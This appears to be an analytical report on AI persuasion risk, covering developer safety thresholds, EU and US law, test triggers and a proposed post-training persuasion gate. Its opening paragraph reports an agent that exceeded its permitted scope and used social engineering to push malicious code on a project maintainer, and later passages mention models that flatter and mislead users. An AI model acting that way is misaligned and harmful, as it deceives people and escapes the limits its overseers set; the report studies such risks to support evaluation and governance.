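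Agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, may have more potential to persuade because they can encounter people while doing other work. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident from that summer in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond the permitted scope. It used social engineering, manipulating people to get past security, to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Opinion trials would not measure this kind of persuasion, which depends on finding the right person and having a plausible reason to contact them. A more capable agent would probably be better at both, even if its arguments were no more convincing.

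## Safety thresholds for persuasion and manipulation

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires extra safeguards. Most thresholds work in four steps, and each step relies on an assumption about how persuasion relates to other abilities:

1. A trigger tells the developer to test a model. If the trigger is a jump in compute or benchmark scores, the developer is assuming that persuasive skill rarely rises without one.
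2. The developer runs a test. A quick automated test is useful only if its results rise and fall with the model's effect on people.
3. Someone compares the result with a set level. A single level for all persuasion assumes that a model that is safe in political conversations is also safe in financial ones.
4. If the model reaches the level, the developer has to respond, for instance with stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Training the model to be less persuasive is an attractive response only if its reasoning survives.

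### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI's first safety framework, a 2023 beta, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, each graded from low to critical. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. The company now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and limits the framework to "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

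A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit these five criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling where content came from. In the meantime, it relies on rules against using its products for political manipulation, campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

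The trials give OpenAI some support on the last criterion, since most of the AI's effect on opinion in the contests with experts had faded within ten months. But an election result stands even if voters later return to their old views. Measurability is also debatable. Researchers can measure changes of opinion directly in consenting adults, whereas nobody can test a biological attack that way. But the criterion requires a measure that closely tracks severe harm, and a ten-point shift on a policy question doesn't.

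Persuasion isn't among OpenAI's "research categories" either, which are for risks that fall short of the criteria but deserve more study. One of these, long-range autonomy, does cover social engineering as a step in an attack that a model carries out alone. So the framework still covers a model that tricks an employee into handing over a password in such an attack, but not one that persuades millions of people of something false. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue rather than a core risk.

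Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite, introducing a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Additional harm means harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI, which helps explain why Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini with information cards rather than with an older model.

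Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially. A model that reached it would need safeguards such as monitoring, user verification and further safety training. It would also need a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model, because it reasons that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself in other ways.

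If persuasion is separable from general reasoning, someone who wants a persuasive model could train a small public one instead of stealing a large one. That would be another reason not to rely on guarding the largest models.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four main risk domains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes more than a dozen pages to it, including a section on testing by outside groups. Akbulut and colleagues describe the trials behind the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, in which Gemini changed beliefs about finance and public policy more than the cards used for comparison did. It is hard to decide whether that amounts to severe harm, because the answer depends on assumptions about who would misuse the model, how many people they would reach and what those people would then do, which trials of this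 kind can't measure.

Other developers vary in how they treat persuasion. Anthropic set no threshold for it in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on the grounds that the ability was not yet understood well enough for a commitment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes assessments of harmful manipulation, weapons and cybersecurity. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory placed most of the models it tested in a "yellow zone" for persuasion and manipulation, past an early-warning line but short of its red line.

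### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can meet them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, always includes four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers.

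OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code, so they have to assess manipulation for the European market even if their own frameworks don't track it. OpenAI's decision therefore matters somewhat less, although developers still have a lot of freedom to choose the tests and set the threshold.

Another part of the AI Act bans subliminal techniques and exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, only when this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers how a model is used, so a model doesn't violate it just by being very persuasive, while a company can violate it by using even a weak model to cheat confused customers.

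California's SB 53 barely covers persuasion. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, a model escaping its developer's control, or a model committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The listed crimes include theft by false pretences, so the law would cover a model that ran an enormous fraud by itself, but not a campaign that changed a million votes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also addresses catastrophes rather than changes of opinion.

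### What sets off a test

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Llama-3.1-8B used about $7.5 \times 10^{23}$, and in the political trials it matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once a reward model chose its replies. That puts it well below the line:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{7.5 \times 10^{23}} \approx 13$$

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so a regulator who counted every part of the system might still have flagged it. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but it would first need a reason to examine one. Lowering the threshold enough to include Llama-3.1-8B would also bring in many ordinary small models that nobody has trained to persuade.

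Compute is an even worse guide to what happens after initial training. Suppose someone trains the same model on 50,000 persuasive conversations of 2,000 tokens each. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^8 = 4.8 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, which here would be $2.5 \times 10^{23}$. The persuasion training would fall short by a factor of about 50,000. That doesn't make the guidelines foolish, since they also have to spare thousands of harmless modifications, but they can't serve as a warning about persuasion.

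Company triggers for reassessing a model have a similar gap. After each post-training run, Google checks whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, based on its origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores. Google may add lighter versions of its risk-specific tests, but the text doesn't require them. If a run made Gemini much more persuasive without changing its size or mathematics score, only those optional tests would be likely to show it.

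OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, along with updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. Fine-tuned versions of a model that was below the "high" level ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless the company has reason to suspect a significant gain. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to this exemption, though he said he was happy overall that the framework had been updated. The exemption is fairly reasonable for biology, because a little training on style is unlikely to teach a model to make a virus, but it is much riskier for persuasion, where a change in post-training is the most likely cause of a large gain. The framework doesn't currently track persuasion, so the exemption has no effect on it at present.

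METR's template has a broader set of triggers. It calls for light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before a model gets new tools or new groups of users. It also calls for a full assessment before release and, for the most capable models, usually every six months.

For persuasion, the post-training trigger matters far more than the compute trigger. Doubling compute adds $1.59 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.5$ points on the pooled slope from the political trials, and only 0.1 on the slope for developer-trained models. Reliably detecting a half-point difference would take about 14,000 people per group. By contrast, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points with no known change in scale.

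### Three kinds of test

| Test | Cost and speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting manipulative tactics in a model's replies | Cheap and automated, with results in hours | Whether anyone changes their mind, and any harm done with selected facts and a polite manner |
| Conversations with simulated users | Cheap enough to repeat for every version of a model | How real people differ from the simulation |
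| Controlled trials with people | Thousands of dollars or more, and days or weeks | Long relationships, targets who don't know they are targets, and serious harm |

Counting tactics is attractive because a developer can do it before anyone outside the company uses the model. DarkBench, one existing benchmark of this kind, looks for tricks such as flattery and attempts to keep a user talking. Akbulut and colleagues hoped that such counts might predict a model's effect on people and so replace some trials, but in their data, how often a model used the tactics didn't consistently predict that effect.

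They still argue that the counts are worth having, because an attempt to bypass someone's judgement wrongs that person even if it fails. This is a good reason to count manipulative tactics, but not to use the count as a measure of persuasive skill. Training a model to avoid the eight listed cues might leave it just as persuasive and make its manipulation harder to detect.

Tests with simulated users do measure persuasion, but only of a program, and nobody knows in advance which of the program's reactions are realistic. A developer who relied on the simulated target in the hidden version of MindGames would have judged o3 safe, although o3 beat human persuaders when the targets were real people. A developer who used Qwen2.5-7B as the target could make the opposite error and overestimate a model's persuasive skill, because padding alone made Qwen2.5-7B easier to persuade.

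Trials with people are also limited because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm and have to measure small stand-ins for it. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing in each high-stakes setting where people will use the model, but this multiplies the cost of the trials.

Evaluators must also decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could get from a model, using versions that almost never refuse and the best available supporting software. It would also consider fine-tuning if it planned to release the parameters. For persuasion, this approach would mean prompting the model to use facts and adding a reward model to choose its replies. A trial of the plain chatbot could understate the model's potential persuasive effect by several points.

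A model's willingness to attempt harmful persuasion should be tested separately from its skill. Kowal and colleagues found in August 2025 that even the most cautious model they tested attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics in about a quarter of cases. Within months, the newest GPT and Claude models almost never did. Willingness is a large part of the risk when people can reach a model only through its developer's website, but skill matters more when anyone can download and retrain the model, because they can train the refusals away.

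### A gate after post-training

A gate is a rule that a model can't go out until it has passed a test. For persuasion, the most useful gate would retest a model after each major change in post-training, even if its benchmark scores had hardly moved. Suppose that a company runs the following trial each time:

- About 810 people talk to the new version and 810 to a reference model, both instructed to persuade.
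- Adjusting for starting opinions leaves ratings with a standard deviation of 14.4 points, as in the earlier examples.
- The company holds the release if the new version is significantly more persuasive.

The standard error of the difference is $14.4 \times \sqrt{2/810} \approx 0.72$ points, so the alarm goes off when the measured gain exceeds $1.96 \times 0.72 \approx 1.4$ points. A true gain of 2 points sets it off 80% of the time, and a gain as large as GPT-4o's 3.5 points almost always does.

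If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is 2.5%. Over 12 harmless updates a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.975^{12} \approx 26\%$. Requiring a second trial to confirm each alarm would cut this to under 1%, but it would also reduce the chance of catching a 2-point gain from 80% to 64%. The company might therefore prefer to keep the single trial and accept a needless delay every few years.

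If the company always compares a new version with the previous one, it can miss gains that build up over several updates. If ten updates each added half a point, each would have only about a 10% chance of setting off the alarm, and there would be a one-in-three chance that none did, although the model had gained 5 points in all. Comparing every version with the same old model prevents this, because the gains accumulate until they are large enough for the trial to detect.

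The cost of testing depends on how many updates get a trial. Suppose each participant costs $6, including fees, so one trial costs about $10,000. Suppose also that 10 of every 100 updates raise persuasion by 2 points and the rest leave it unchanged. The company can test every update, or use a cheaper signal to choose which to test. Assume that simulated users flag 70% of the real rises and 20% of the other updates. Assume that a jump in benchmark scores also flags 20% of the other updates, and that it flags 80% of the real rises if persuasion follows general ability closely, but only the same 20% if the two are independent.

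| Updates that get a human trial | Trials | Real rises caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 8.0 | 2.3 | $970,000 |
| Those flagged by simulated users | 25 | 5.6 | 0.5 | $240,000 |
| Those with a benchmark jump, if persuasion follows general ability | 26 | 6.4 | 0.5 | $250,000 |
| Those with a benchmark jump, if persuasion is independent | 20 | 1.6 | 0.5 | $190,000 |

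If persuasion is independent of general ability, the benchmark trigger is no better than choosing updates at random. These rates are invented, and the real ones are probably between the last two rows. Testing every update costs less than a million dollars even for 100 updates, which is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. The delay may be a bigger objection, especially if the company wants results from several countries and kinds of decision. But it could run the trials alongside its other safety tests.

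Deciding which changes count as major is harder, because developers adjust their models constantly. A sensible rule would depend on what the training rewards, since size and compute aren't enough to decide. Developers would run a trial after any training that rewards user approval, time spent talking or a change in the user's opinion, but might not need one after training that rewards only working code. They would still need to test exempt updates occasionally, because training for reasoning could also make a model more persuasive.

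This gate detects increases only. If the reference model is already dangerously persuasive, every later version can pass.

### Whether to have a threshold at all

Some objections to gating persuasion would remain even with perfect tests. Persuasion, unlike making a nerve agent, is part of ordinary argument, teaching and medicine. Costello and colleagues found that standard GPT-4o was about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories as into them. A gate based on persuasive effect alone would hold back a model for being good at either, and might give developers a reason to make their models worse at explaining why vaccines are safe.

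To measure harmful persuasion separately, a developer could run one trial of how far the model, with its normal safeguards, moves people towards a false belief, and another of how far it moves them away from one. Telling GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments cut the first effect by more than half and left the second about the same, so safeguards can affect the two differently. This method works for claims with a known answer. On immigration or the monarchy, people don't agree which position is false, and a company that chose one would be taking a political side.

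Another objection is that harm depends on use and reach. Even the most persuasive model does little damage if few people talk to it, while a mediocre one built into a popular app might do a lot. This is partly true of cyberattacks too, since they need an attacker and a target, but developers still test models for cyberattack capabilities. Under its framework, Google already considers the scope of a release when it assesses the remaining risk. Developers could do the same for persuasion and set a stricter standard for a companion app with millions of daily users than for a research tool with a few hundred.

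OpenAI's alternative is to set rules for use and look for people who break them. Monitoring helps because a thousand accounts pushing the same story are easier to recognise as manipulation than any one of their messages. But the developer has to be able to see the conversations, which it can't do when people run a model on their own computers. Safeguards on hosted models aren't secure either. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, although for some kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other.

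Rules for use also cover only manipulation that someone intends. They don't apply to a model that has learned from user feedback to flatter and mislead, or to one whose habits of judgement gradually influence the analysts who work with it. No user has broken a rule in those cases, so the developer has nobody to ban and must test the model to find the problem.

A company could run a persuasion trial after every major change in post-training and publish the result without making release depend on it. Outsiders would then learn about a gain like GPT-4o's from the developer instead of from academics months later, and the trial would cost the same either way. The company would mainly lose credibility by not committing to a response in advance, because it's much easier to decide that a 4-point gain is acceptable once a model is ready to sell.
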